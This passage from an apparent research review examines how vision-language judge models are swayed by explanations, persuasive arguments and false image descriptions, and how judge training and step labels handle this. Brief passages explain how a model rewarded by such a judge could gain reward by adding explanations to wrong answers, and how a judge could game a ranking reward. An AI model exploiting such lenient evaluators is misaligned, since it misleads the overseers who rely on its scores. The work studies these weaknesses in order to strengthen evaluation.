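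With other mixtures of answers, the same two rejection rates produce very different accuracies:

| Share of answers that are right | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.8% | 34.6% |
| 46.7% (the main set) | 58.4% | 56.5% |
| 90% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

In the last row, the explanations seem to make the judge better, even though it catches fewer wrong answers. Something similar happened to one judge on the main set. With plausible explanations, Gemma 3-27B's accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points, while its correct rejection rate fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points.

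These judges would overstate the model's performance if used to score a benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini answered 46.7% of the main set correctly. At the average rejection rates, a judge would accept about 66.5% of its answers when shown no explanations and about 79.3% when shown its chains of thought.

In training, this kind of leniency would also reward a model for adding explanations to wrong answers. Suppose the model is rewarded whenever the judge accepts its answer. If it started with a wrong answer and no explanation, switching to a right answer would raise its chance of reward by 19.1 percentage points. Keeping the wrong answer and adding a chain of thought would raise that chance by 13.8 points.

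### Which judges resisted

A chain of thought lowered the correct rejection rate by an average of about 21 percentage points for the eight open-weight judges and about 5 for the six proprietary ones. The table gives percentages for eight of the 14 judges, including how often each answered the questions correctly itself.

| Judge | Own accuracy | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | With chain of thought | Right answers rejected, no explanation | With chain of thought |
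|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.9 | 40.6 | 30.2 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.9 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2 | 17.7 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47.2 | 28.1 | 34.4 | 22.6 | 21.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42.8 | 41.7 | 12.5 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.0 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6 | 40.6 | 32.3 | 33.3 | 9.5 |

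Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only judges that rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with plausible explanations. The content of the explanation hardly mattered for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose criterion moved slightly towards rejection (by +0.11 or +0.12) whether the explanation was plausible or empty. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also improved with the empty explanation, so the gain didn't come only from useful information in the text.

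Neither case has an obvious cause. Gemini 3 Flash answered more of the questions correctly than any other judge, yet it lost about 10 points. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the fast and affordable model of its family, so resistance wasn't limited to flagship models. Reasoning may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro a little, because the researchers set each proprietary judge to its lowest available reasoning level, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. The study therefore doesn't show how these judges would perform with extended reasoning.

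GPT-5.4 mini rejected the fewest wrong answers even with no explanation. It was marking its own answers, so it may have repeated its own misreadings.

### The image still counts for something

The blank-image test mentioned earlier covered four of the six conditions and 11 of the judges. Discriminability was lower with the blank image in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition. These are the average rejection rates:

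| Explanation | Wrong answers, real image | Right answers, real image | Wrong answers, blank image | Right answers, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 25.9% | 59.9% | 54.3% |
| Plain justification | 25.7% | 12.8% | 37.1% | 29.6% |
| Chain of thought | 25.0% | 11.0% | 34.4% | 26.0% |
| Persuasive argument | 25.6% | 12.1% | 35.8% | 28.1% |

With no explanation, the judges rejected wrong answers 16.7 points more often than right ones when they had the real image, but only 5.6 points more often when it was blank. With a chain of thought, the difference was 14.0 points with the real image and 8.4 with the blank one.

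Judges shown a blank image had good reason to accept nothing, yet a chain of thought cut the share of wrong answers they rejected from 59.9% to 34.4%. The judges also differed greatly from one another in how they handled missing evidence. With a chain of thought and a blank image, Qwen3-VL-32B rejected 81.2% of wrong answers and 75.0% of right ones, while InternVL3.5-8B rejected 8.3% and 3.6%.

### Wrong answers to easy questions

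When judges answered the main set's questions themselves, they got only 52.1% right. A judge that doesn't know the answer might reasonably give some weight to a coherent explanation. The 70 easy questions test how judges respond when they do know the answer. For each question, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a deliberately wrong answer with supporting reasoning, then turned that reasoning into persuasive arguments.

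The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly on their own. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers without explanations and 77% with persuasive arguments. This rejection rate fell for 11 of the 14 judges. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, but its rejection rate fell by 6.2 points.

The drop is smaller than on the main set, so being able to answer the question probably offers some protection. But even without an explanation, Flash-Lite accepted 13.6% of the wrong answers to questions it could answer perfectly, so it didn't always use that ability when judging. This set contains only wrong answers, so it can't show whether the explanations changed discriminability or the criterion.

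### A box around the wrong object

A rationale can also point to the part of the image it relies on. The researchers tested this with 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes and 12 of the judges. Each question had one right and one wrong proposed answer, and both named objects that were in the picture. In one condition, the judge received a plain justification and a copy of the image with a red box around the object named in the answer.

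The box showed where the object was, but not whether that object answered the question. Judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they came with no explanation, 57.5% when they came with a plain justification, and 50.3% when they came with both the justification and the box. Adding the box lowered the rejection rate for right answers only from 4.0% to 3.6%, though there was little room for improvement.

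On a chart, a box around the 2022 bar would likewise help a judge find the bar, but it wouldn't confirm rationale B's claim that the bar stands at 60. A careful judge could use the box to check that claim sooner, but most judges in this test seem to have treated it as further support for the answer.

Luna's resistance also weakened on these questions. It rejected 75.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 70.8% with a plain justification.

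### When the answer is part of the explanation

The main experiment puts the proposed answer and its explanation in separate fields. Judges receive most rationales as one piece of text with the answer at the end, so the researchers also tested that format on six open-weight judges. They scored the four verdicts from 0 for "definitely incorrect" to 1 for "definitely correct".

Wrong answers without an explanation averaged about 0.55 in both formats. A plain justification raised the average by 0.14 when the fields were separate and by 0.23 when they were merged. Ratings of right answers also rose more in the merged format, by 0.19 compared with 0.15. The judge may be less able to score an answer on its own when it is the last sentence of an argument. The difference between formats suggests that the main results understate the problem for ordinary rationales, at least for these six judges.

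Having the judge write out its own reasoning before the verdict didn't solve the problem. The justification then raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.12 instead of 0.14, but those ratings started at 0.62 instead of 0.55, so they ended higher.

### Telling the judge to be careful

The researchers tried five remedies, each a single extra sentence in the instructions, on ten judges that received persuasive arguments. The conservative prompt told the judge to be conservative about accepting the answer. The solve-first prompt told it to work out its own answer before checking the proposed one. These are the average rejection rates, with *d′* and *c* calculated from them as before:

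| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Persuasive argument | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| With conservative prompt | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| With solve-first prompt | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |

The gains of 25% and 13% that the paper gives are relative; the prompts raised the correct rejection rate by 6.0 and 3.1 percentage points. They also led judges to reject more right answers than judges did with the argument alone. On average, the prompts mostly moved the judges' cut-off part of the way back, without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same analysis to models' refusals of unsafe requests, and its title states a similar result.

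The effects varied widely from judge to judge. About three-quarters of the conservative prompt's average gain came from Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, whose rejection rates rose by about 22 points for wrong answers and 15 points for right ones. For the other eight judges, the rejection rate for wrong answers rose by only about 2 points on average, and for InternVL3.5-8B it fell by 1 point.

Warning the judge that the explanation might bias it, or might be persuasive, raised the average by less than one point. Asking it to summarise the explanation first lowered the average slightly, but individual judges changed a lot in both directions. Qwen3-VL-8B's correct rejection rate rose from 15.7% to 31.1%, while Gemma 3-12B's fell from 25.8% to 15.8%.

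This may not have been a fair test of the solve-first prompt. The instructions still required the judge to output only the letter of its verdict, and most proprietary judges had little or no hidden reasoning in which to solve the question. A stronger version would have the judge write its own answer before receiving the proposed one.

### Explanations can also make a judge stricter

Experiments without images show that explanations don't always make judges more likely to accept an answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave language models short answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning behind them. On one set of questions, where 23.2% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B accepted about 50% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted about 29% of the wrong answers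 without the reasoning and 8% with it, but its rejection of right answers rose from 9% to about 44%. Its overall accuracy still improved because most of the answers were wrong.

The shift towards rejection is even clearer in an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Five language models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and whenever a recommendation contained an error, the models were given the review that exposed it. They caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however detailed the accompanying account of the recommender's checks was. But as that account became more detailed, they rejected more correct recommendations. The most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

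Those models had been told that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, which may explain part of the difference from JUPE. The form of the evidence probably matters too. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) inserted false statements into models' reasoning and gave the models the correcting evidence as either an image or an equivalent written description. On questions about everyday scenes, the models recovered 35.5 points more often with the written version.

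False text can also override an image when no judging is involved. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) paired pictures of abnormal scenes with false descriptions, and GPT-5.1 scored 7.9%. A report on the image written without access to the false text scored 49.7%. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges also tend to follow a response's text over the image.

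### A right answer with a false explanation

JUPE's judges assess only the answer, not the steps behind it. On the bar chart question, a judge who accepted rationale B would be scored as correct even though the rationale misreads the bars. When explanations lead judges to accept more right answers, that counts as an improvement in the analysis, even if some of those explanations misdescribe the image.

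The mismatched explanations can have the reverse effect, leading a judge to reject a right answer because its explanation concerns a different chart. JUPE counts that rejection as an error, but it would be correct if the judge's task were to grade the explanation.

The researchers didn't label the individual statements in the explanations as true or false. Four people rated a sample of 60 items, but they checked only whether the explanations were readable and made a coherent case for the answer. Numerical answers counted as right if they were within 5% of the correct value, so an answer based on a slightly misread bar could be marked right.

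A smaller test came closer to judging the rationale by having five judges consider the answer's correctness, its grounding in the image and the quality of the explanation together. A plain justification still lowered their correct rejection rate from 43.6% to 35.3% and their incorrect rejection rate from 24.9% to 12.8%. But the judges gave only a single verdict on the answer, so a judge that detected a false reading could not mark it separately.

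## Does the judge fail to see the error, or see it and ignore it?

Suppose a judge receives the bar chart and accepts rationale B, which puts the bars at 45 and 60. It may have misread the bars, or it may read them correctly as 40 and 55 when asked and still accept B's numbers. JUPE's rejection rates look the same either way, but the remedies differ. The first problem requires better chart reading, whereas a judge with the second problem needs to check B's numbers against what it can already read.

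### Ranking two responses, then answering a question

Park and colleagues tried to separate these cases by testing the same model twice. They used images and questions from Chen and colleagues' benchmark and made pairs of responses. One response in each pair is correct. In the other, only claims about the image are false, such as a count, a colour or a position, and the reasoning still follows from them. The test works like this:

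1. The judge scores both responses with the image in front of it. It makes an error if the false response scores at least as high as the correct one, so a tie counts as an error.
2. Separately, the same model answers a direct question about the image.
3. If it gets the direct question wrong as well, Park and colleagues attribute the error to poor perception. If it gets the question right, they attribute the error to response anchoring, which means relying on the response's description of the image instead of the model's own perception.

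They report results for two judges of the same size, a general vision-language model and Flex-Judge, which learned to judge from text-only examples. The percentages are shares of all pairs.

| Judge | Errors | Direct question also wrong (poor perception) | Direct question right (response anchoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

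Anchoring accounts for more than half of each judge's errors, and Park and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that it is a bigger problem than poor perception. But its share could be high simply because these models answer most direct questions correctly, which leaves more pairs on which anchoring can occur.

To compare the risks, we would also need to know how often a judge failed the direct question but still ranked the pair correctly. Suppose a judge that fails the question ranks the pair at random. The 14.0% of pairs where Qwen failed the question and ranked wrongly would then be half of its failures, so it would have failed on 28% of pairs and passed on 72%. It passed but ranked wrongly on 16.4% of pairs, so its error rate after passing would be 16.4 / 72, or about 23%, compared with 50% after failing. On that assumption, perceiving the image correctly cuts the risk of error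 by more than half, even though most errors come from pairs where the model passed.

The 23% is still high for a model that can answer the question. Zou and colleagues found a similar weakness using a different method. Their judges often favoured the more informative answer even when they could recognise that it conflicted with the image.

### Why two kinds of error are easier to catch than one

Park and colleagues also made responses with errors in both perception and reasoning. For the bar chart, the three versions might look like this:

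| Version | Readings | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 and 55 | 55 − 40 = 15 |
| False perception | 40 and 60 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| False perception and false reasoning | 40 and 60 | 60 − 40 = 30 |

A judge can reject the third version without looking at the chart, because 60 − 40 isn't 30, but it has to read the 2022 bar to reject the second. The two judges preferred the correct response to one with both kinds of error more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by more than 10% when the incorrect response had only a perception error.

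Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges relied on flaws in the reasoning. That is plausible, but a response with two errors also gives a judge two chances to find one. Testing a version with correct readings and a false subtraction, like rationale C, would have helped to tell these explanations apart. If judges caught that version about as often as the one with both errors, the false reading would be contributing little to detection.

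### Does a direct question show what the judge saw?

Distinguishing poor perception from anchoring assumes that a model sees the same things in an image when it judges a response as when it answers a question. There are several reasons to doubt this.

A direct question, such as one asking for the height of the 2022 bar, tells the model which detail to check. A judge reading a long response has to decide which of its many claims to check, and it may never check the false one. It would then answer the direct question correctly but still misrank the pair because it missed the error, rather than because it saw the error and ignored it.

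The response can also change what the judge takes the image to show. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a response states that an infographic gives Russia 8.2 hospital beds per 1,000 people. The bar chart has no figure for Russia, and people gave the response 1 out of 5. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking gave it full marks. In its reasoning, the model listed 8.2 for Russia among the chart's values and wrote that it had confirmed the number. If the same model noticed the missing bar when asked directly, the test would count this as anchoring, even though the model seems to have treated the number as visible in the chart while judging. Lai and Huang's experiment with false descriptions gives similar evidence.

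Lucky guesses create a different problem, because they make poor perception look like anchoring. If a judge can't make out the relevant detail in 20% of pairs but guesses the answer to the direct question correctly in a quarter of those, it would pass by luck on 5% of all pairs. If it misranked half of that 5%, 2.5% of all pairs would be wrongly counted as anchoring. Moving 2.5 percentage points from anchoring to poor perception would make poor perception the larger category for both judges in the table.

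The wording of the question matters too. A model that reads both bars 5 too high would correctly answer that sales rose by 15, but it would get the height of either bar wrong.

Park and colleagues' test could also err in the other direction, by counting anchoring as poor perception. This could happen if a judge perceives enough to reason with but fails a direct question about the image. Models may have done this in *Do You See Me* (2025), which pairs a perception question with a reasoning question about the same image. In several cases, they answered the reasoning question correctly but failed the question about the visual elements it depended on.

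But some of those right answers were based on misreadings. The researchers checked the written responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they had tested at the time, and found perception errors in 29.0% of the responses that reached the right answer. So when a model fails a direct question, it has often misread the image, even if its final answer is right.

Both of Park and colleagues' categories probably occur, but the exact split between them is less certain than it appears in the table. Response anchoring covers seeing an error and ignoring it, but also never checking the claim, and misreading the image because of the claim.

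### Training a judge on graded responses

Park and colleagues used the three kinds of response to train a judge called Perception-Judge. They started with an existing collection of preferred and rejected responses, and kept a preferred response only if it matched the known correct answer. A strong vision-language model such as GPT-5 then listed up to six visual details that the question depended on but didn't mention. The model used these details to write one version of the response with false perception and another with both false perception and false reasoning.

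The resulting set has about 3,000 triples. General questions about images make up 45% of it, charts make up 7%, and the rest covers science, mathematics, scanned text and image quality.

Both altered versions must end in a wrong answer, so the set excludes rationales like B, where two misreadings cancel out. A judge could therefore learn to rank these triples by checking only the final answers against the image. That is useful, but the judge wouldn't learn to reject a rationale that misdescribes the image and still gets the answer right.

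During training, the judge scores the three responses, and the scores put them in order. The reward depends on how close that order is to the intended one, which is correct first, false perception second, and both errors last. Park and colleagues define it through an edit distance between the two orders, but the values they list amount to a simple rule:

reward = (number of pairs in the right order) / 3

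Three responses form three pairs, so the reward can be 1, ⅔, ⅓ or 0. The reward is also 0 if the judge doesn't use the required output format.

A judge that checks only the reasoning can earn most of this reward by putting the response with both errors last and guessing the order of the other two. It would earn 1 half the time and ⅔ the other half, or 5/6 on average. To do better, it has to tell the correct response from the one with false perception. The training method, group relative policy optimization, strengthens this incentive. It samples five judgments of each triple and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Once all five put the worst response last, their rewards can differ only because of how they order the other two.

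Training Flex-Judge-VL-7B this way reduced its errors on the perception-only pairs from 23.5% to 14.3%. Errors where the judge also answered the direct question wrong fell from 9.4% to 6.7%, and errors where it answered that question right fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. So most of the improvement came from pairs where Park and colleagues would attribute the error to anchoring, which fits the aim of the training.

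The test pairs contain the same kinds of alteration as the training data, though, so the judge may have learned to recognise how a model writes false details. Running the judge on the same pairs without the image would help to rule this out. If it still ranked most pairs correctly, it would be relying on the wording.

Agreement with human preferences improved much less. On Chen and colleagues' pairs, excluding ties, Flex-Judge's agreement rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. The same training raised Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking's agreement from 66.3% to 69.1%. Agreement for a 32-billion-parameter version of Flex-Judge rose from 69.4% to 70.9%.

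A further comparison shows that the altered responses produced only part of this gain. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B in three ways, each with 10,000 samples. The ranking distance in the table measures how far the judge's order of several responses is from the human order, so lower is better.

| Training | Agreement on pairs | Ranking distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 0.517 |
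| Ordinary preference pairs | 64.1% | 0.515 |
| Pairs with altered responses | 64.4% | 0.513 |
| Triples with the ranking reward | 64.8% | 0.500 |

Ordinary preference pairs account for 1.8 of the 2.5 points gained on pairs. The ranking reward made a clearer difference to the ordering of several responses, which it trains directly. None of these figures measures perception separately, so they don't show how much ordinary preference pairs would have reduced the 23.5% error rate.

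Perception-Judge still fails when the visual details are subtle or the image implies a three-dimensional structure, and when a response involves complex reasoning.

### Inserting errors into good answers

Park and colleagues' main test used two small judges. Khan and colleagues tested much stronger ones with FOCUS, a benchmark from April 2026. The half that matters for rationales covers written answers about images, and the other half covers models that generate images.

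They chose 600 questions from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an answer to each, and people reviewed the answers. The same model then inserted errors of 18 kinds, in four groups:

| Group | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 500 | A red car becomes a blue car |
| Semantic interpretation | 178 | A kimono becomes a sari |
| Visual reasoning | 388 | A population increase of 15% becomes 12% |
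| Long-form writing | 187 | A daytime scene gets a bright moon |

People compared every altered answer with the original, with the changed words highlighted. They counted an alteration as an error only if it was subtle but deserved a lower score, which left 1,253 errors. Khan and colleagues also kept 473 alterations that didn't deserve a lower score, such as paraphrases, to test whether judges would penalize them anyway.

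Some errors carry through a whole calculation. In one question, a billboard shows a city's goal of increasing its number of active commuters from 20,000 by 25%. The altered answer gives the goal as 20%, so its total for other commuters is 76,000 instead of 75,000. Every later step follows correctly from the wrong percentage, so a judge has to read the billboard to find the mistake.

Other errors can be spotted from the text alone. When one question asks which animal spilled a mug of coffee, the altered answer swaps the cat and the dog, so it describes a dog that is asleep under a desk while actively licking its paw. And 131 of the errors only make an answer vaguer, for example by calling a Tesla a vehicle, or leave out a detail. A judge that misses one of these hasn't accepted a false claim about the image.

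### How often four strong judges missed the errors

The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, all of them with the image and set to their highest level of reasoning. They worked in three formats, and the definition of a miss differs between them:

- When the judge scores one answer at a time, it misses an error if the altered answer gets the same score as the original. If it gives separate scores for aspects such as clarity and visual grounding, it misses an error only if every relevant score stays the same.
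- When it compares the two answers, it misses an error if it doesn't pick the original as the sole winner.
- When it scores the altered answer with the original as a reference, it misses an error if it gives full marks.

These are the percentages of errors that each judge missed:

| Format and instructions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, plain | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
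| One answer, with rubric | 36.6 | 44.8 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| One answer, by aspect | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| One answer, by aspect with rubric | 27.9 | 26.4 | 24.6 | 37.6 |
| Two answers, plain | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Two answers, with rules | 13.3 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 13.6 |
| Two answers, by aspect | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Two answers, by aspect with rules | 11.9 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 14.7 |
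| One answer, with reference | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that judges are most reliable when they compare two answers and least reliable when they score one. When the judges scored single answers, they missed errors of visual grounding and semantic interpretation most often. They missed these errors far less often when they compared answers.

Comparing two answers likely helps partly because it points the judge to the error. The answers are almost identical, so if one mentions rainbow sprinkles on a cupcake and the other mentions chocolate ones, the judge has a specific detail to check. A single answer offers no such hint. If a judge misses an error in a single answer but catches it in a comparison, it could evidently see the detail but hadn't checked it. Real rationales rarely come in nearly identical pairs, so comparison will probably help less in practice.

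Guessing also makes comparison look better. Suppose a judge that detects no difference picks one of the two answers at random. It would pick the original half the time, so Gemini's 13.1% miss rate would mean it failed to detect about 26% of the errors. That isn't far below the 32.3% it missed when scoring single answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest errors in every version of the comparison. It also wrote the original answers and inserted the errors, which may have given it an advantage over the other three.

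### Harmless edits changed the scores too

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each judge's score for a single answer changed. A changed score doesn't prove that the judge found the error. The 473 harmless edits serve as a check, because they shouldn't change the score.

| Judge | Plain instructions, error | Plain instructions, harmless edit | By aspect with rubric, error | By aspect with rubric, harmless edit |
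|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7 | 56.6 | 72.1 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4 | 56.9 | 75.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.4 | 50.0 | 62.4 | 53.9 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their scores almost as often after harmless edits as after errors. The miss rates for single answers therefore understate how often these judges miss errors, since many apparent detections may be score changes that would have happened without an error.

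Scoring by aspect seems to lower the miss rate partly because there are more scores that can change. If three relevant scores each had a 15% chance of changing at random, at least one would change 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³). Khan and colleagues suggest that scoring by aspect makes judges too sensitive to harmless differences.

These percentages don't measure how much a score changed, so a judge could still have lowered its scores more for errors than for harmless edits. Some harmless edits may also have been borderline cases that people chose not to penalise.

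The judges had a similar problem when they compared two answers. They could declare a tie, but did so for fewer than a quarter of the harmless edits. If they usually picked the original when they didn't declare a tie, some of their success with real errors may reflect a preference for the original's wording.

### When the judge doesn't need to see the error

The format with a reference comes closest to ruling out poor perception as a cause. The reference is the original answer, so it differs from the altered answer only in the inserted error. A judge can find the difference by comparing the two texts, without using the image. The four judges still gave full marks to between 15.1% and 21.8% of the altered answers.

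The judges may have overlooked the difference, or noticed it and considered it too small to matter. The second explanation is reasonable when an answer calls a Tesla a vehicle. But vaguer or shorter answers like this make up only about 10% of the errors, so even if the judges gave all of them full marks, they must also have missed other errors.

Khan and colleagues then replaced the references with newly generated answers that were correct but worded differently. Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. This setup is closer to how people use references in practice, where a correct response seldom repeats the reference word for word.

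Khan and colleagues reran one version each of single-answer scoring and comparison with low, medium and high levels of reasoning. Higher levels helped the judges score single answers about images, but generally made their comparisons worse. If the judges had missed errors only because they hadn't spent long enough checking the image, more reasoning should have helped in both formats.

### Errors that the judge names but doesn't penalise

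A judge's written explanation is more direct evidence than its answer to a separate question, because the judge writes the explanation while judging. If the explanation mentions an error but the score is unchanged, the judge noticed the error but ignored it.

Khan and colleagues searched their Gemini judge's explanations for errors that it had seen but ignored. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each explanation and decided whether the judge had identified any mistake. Counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly, though more for single answers than for comparisons.

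The paper concludes that judges often recognise errors without lowering the score, but this analysis suggests this was fairly uncommon, at least for Gemini. The true number may be even smaller, because Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for any mistake, not specifically the one Khan and colleagues inserted.

In most of the cases Gemini missed, its explanation didn't identify any mistake. This suggests that a strong judge seldom points out an error and then disregards it. If a judge's explanation never mentions the cupcake's sprinkles, the judge may have misread them or may not have checked them against the image. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that small judges often misrank a pair despite answering the direct question correctly.

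## Do step-by-step judges catch false statements about the image?

Khan and colleagues' judges scored whole answers, so they could pass over a false detail without ever considering it. A step-by-step judge has to give a verdict on every statement, including "the 2022 bar stands at 60", which ought to make misreadings harder to miss. But the rest of the rationale may give the judge no help. In rationale B, only the two readings are false, and the judge has to compare them with the chart. (A text-only judge can match steps to a worked solution instead, if somebody has written one.)

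### A false step followed by a correct one

One of the labelled examples that Reddy and colleagues used to train HumblePRM has the same structure as B. The image is a photograph of baseball players, and the user asks which team is playing.

| Step | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The uniforms and logos are too blurry to read | False |
| Calibration | Because they are too blurry, nobody can confirm the team | True |
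| Response | Declines to name the team | False |

The first step is false because the photograph isn't blurry. Reddy and colleagues, like Gui and colleagues, score each step given the steps before it. They label the second step true because nobody could confirm the team from the logos if they were illegible. The response also follows from the earlier steps, but it is labelled false. Its label therefore seems to depend on whether it suits the photograph as well as on whether it follows from those steps.

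With labels like these, a judge that misses both of B's readings will find nothing else wrong and give B full marks.

A judge can catch a misreading and still give the whole solution a high score, depending on how it combines the step scores. If a false reading scores 0 and the nine valid steps after it score 1, the average is 0.9 and the lowest score is 0. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods by having a step judge pick the best of eight solutions from the vision-language model InternVL2.5-8B. The answers were right 41.1% of the time with averaging and 40.4% with the lowest score, compared with 32.8% without a judge. So averaging didn't hurt the choice of answers, but these figures don't show how many of the chosen solutions misdescribed the image.

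Step labels changed what a model learned in an experiment by Reddy and colleagues, who trained the same small model with either HumblePRM or a matching outcome reward model. On ambiguous images, the model declined to commit to an answer because of the ambiguity 61.6% of the time after training with HumblePRM and 48.3% after training with the outcome reward model. On clear images, the two versions were about equally accurate.

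However, of the 3,000 training rationales, 750 have a false perception step and another 750 have a false calibration step, but none has both. A judge trained on them could learn that whatever follows a false perception step is sound, which won't always be true in practice.

### When the final answer decides the labels

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so Wang and colleagues labelled their training data automatically. Their set, VisualPRM400K, has about 400,000 solutions with 2 million steps. For each step *i*, a model continues the solution from that point 16 times, and the step's expected accuracy is

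*mc*ᵢ = (continuations that reach the right answer) / (continuations sampled)

The step counts as correct if *mc*ᵢ is above 0, so one successful continuation out of 16 is enough.

This rule would probably label every step in B correct. Once the rationale has misread the bars as 45 and 60, almost any continuation will subtract them and get the right answer, 15. The step that misreads the first bar could also be labeled correct if even one continuation misread the second bar by the same amount or went back and corrected the first. A judge trained on such labels learns to recognize steps that can lead to the right answer, and these sometimes include false statements about the image.

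Wang and colleagues tried requiring a higher expected accuracy, but the resulting judge performed worse. A stricter cut-off wouldn't help with B anyway, because nearly all continuations from its two readings would succeed.

About 10% of the steps in VisualPRM400K were automatically labelled incorrect. In a separate set for the same project, people labelled 32% of the steps incorrect, not counting steps that contribute nothing. The two sets have different questions, answered by different models, so the automatic labels may be less lenient than this comparison suggests.

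### Training with and without perception labels

Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, took step labels from another model instead. GPT-4.1 wrote solutions that describe the image before reasoning about it. OpenAI's o4-mini checked the steps against the image and stopped at the first error. Among samples marked incorrect, o4-mini's labels agreed with labels based on continuations only about 20% of the time.

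Of the errors o4-mini found, 86% were in perception steps. This share is probably too high for solutions in general, because perception steps come first and o4-mini stopped checking each solution at its first error. Also, 88% of the error labels come from abstract pattern puzzles in the RAVEN dataset, and o4-mini found a mistake in 97% of the solutions to those puzzles. If o4-mini was too strict about them, many of the labels are wrong.

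Ong and colleagues trained judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters on this data, and other versions without the perception labels. The paper says in one place that they hid the labels on perception steps, and in another that they left out samples with perception errors. Either way, the training data for these versions contained no perception steps marked wrong.

The test has 1,000 true descriptions of puzzle images and 1,000 copies in which GPT-4.1 changed one small detail. These are the judges' F1 scores, along with those of the untrained models they started from:

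| Size | Untrained model | Trained without perception labels | Trained with perception labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 46.8 | 33.3 | 66.8 |
| 7 billion | 56.3 | 33.3 | 70.3 |

F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind that are right, with recall, the share of the steps of that kind that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for incorrect ones. A judge that calls all 2,000 steps correct would get:

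| | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5 | 0, as it marks none |
| Recall | 1,000 / 1,000 = 1 | 0 / 1,000 = 0 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667 | 0 |

The average is 0.333, or 33.3, which is what both judges scored. If either had marked a single altered step incorrect and every true step correct, its score would have rounded to 33.4. A judge that marked every step incorrect would also score 33.3, but Ong and colleagues report that these judges tended to mark every perception step correct.

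Training without perception labels therefore left the judges worse at this task than the untrained models, because they accepted any description of the image. Adding the labels fixed this only in part. Judges trained with them scored 70.3, which corresponds to about 70% accuracy if a judge makes as many mistakes on true steps as on altered ones.

Perception labels made less difference when the judges chose among solutions. This table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks when the 7-billion-parameter judge picked the answer.

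| Model writing the solutions | No judge | Judge without perception labels | Judge with perception labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0 | 51.5 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 47.7 | 52.5 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 51.8 | 58.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.0 | 62.9 | 63.5 |

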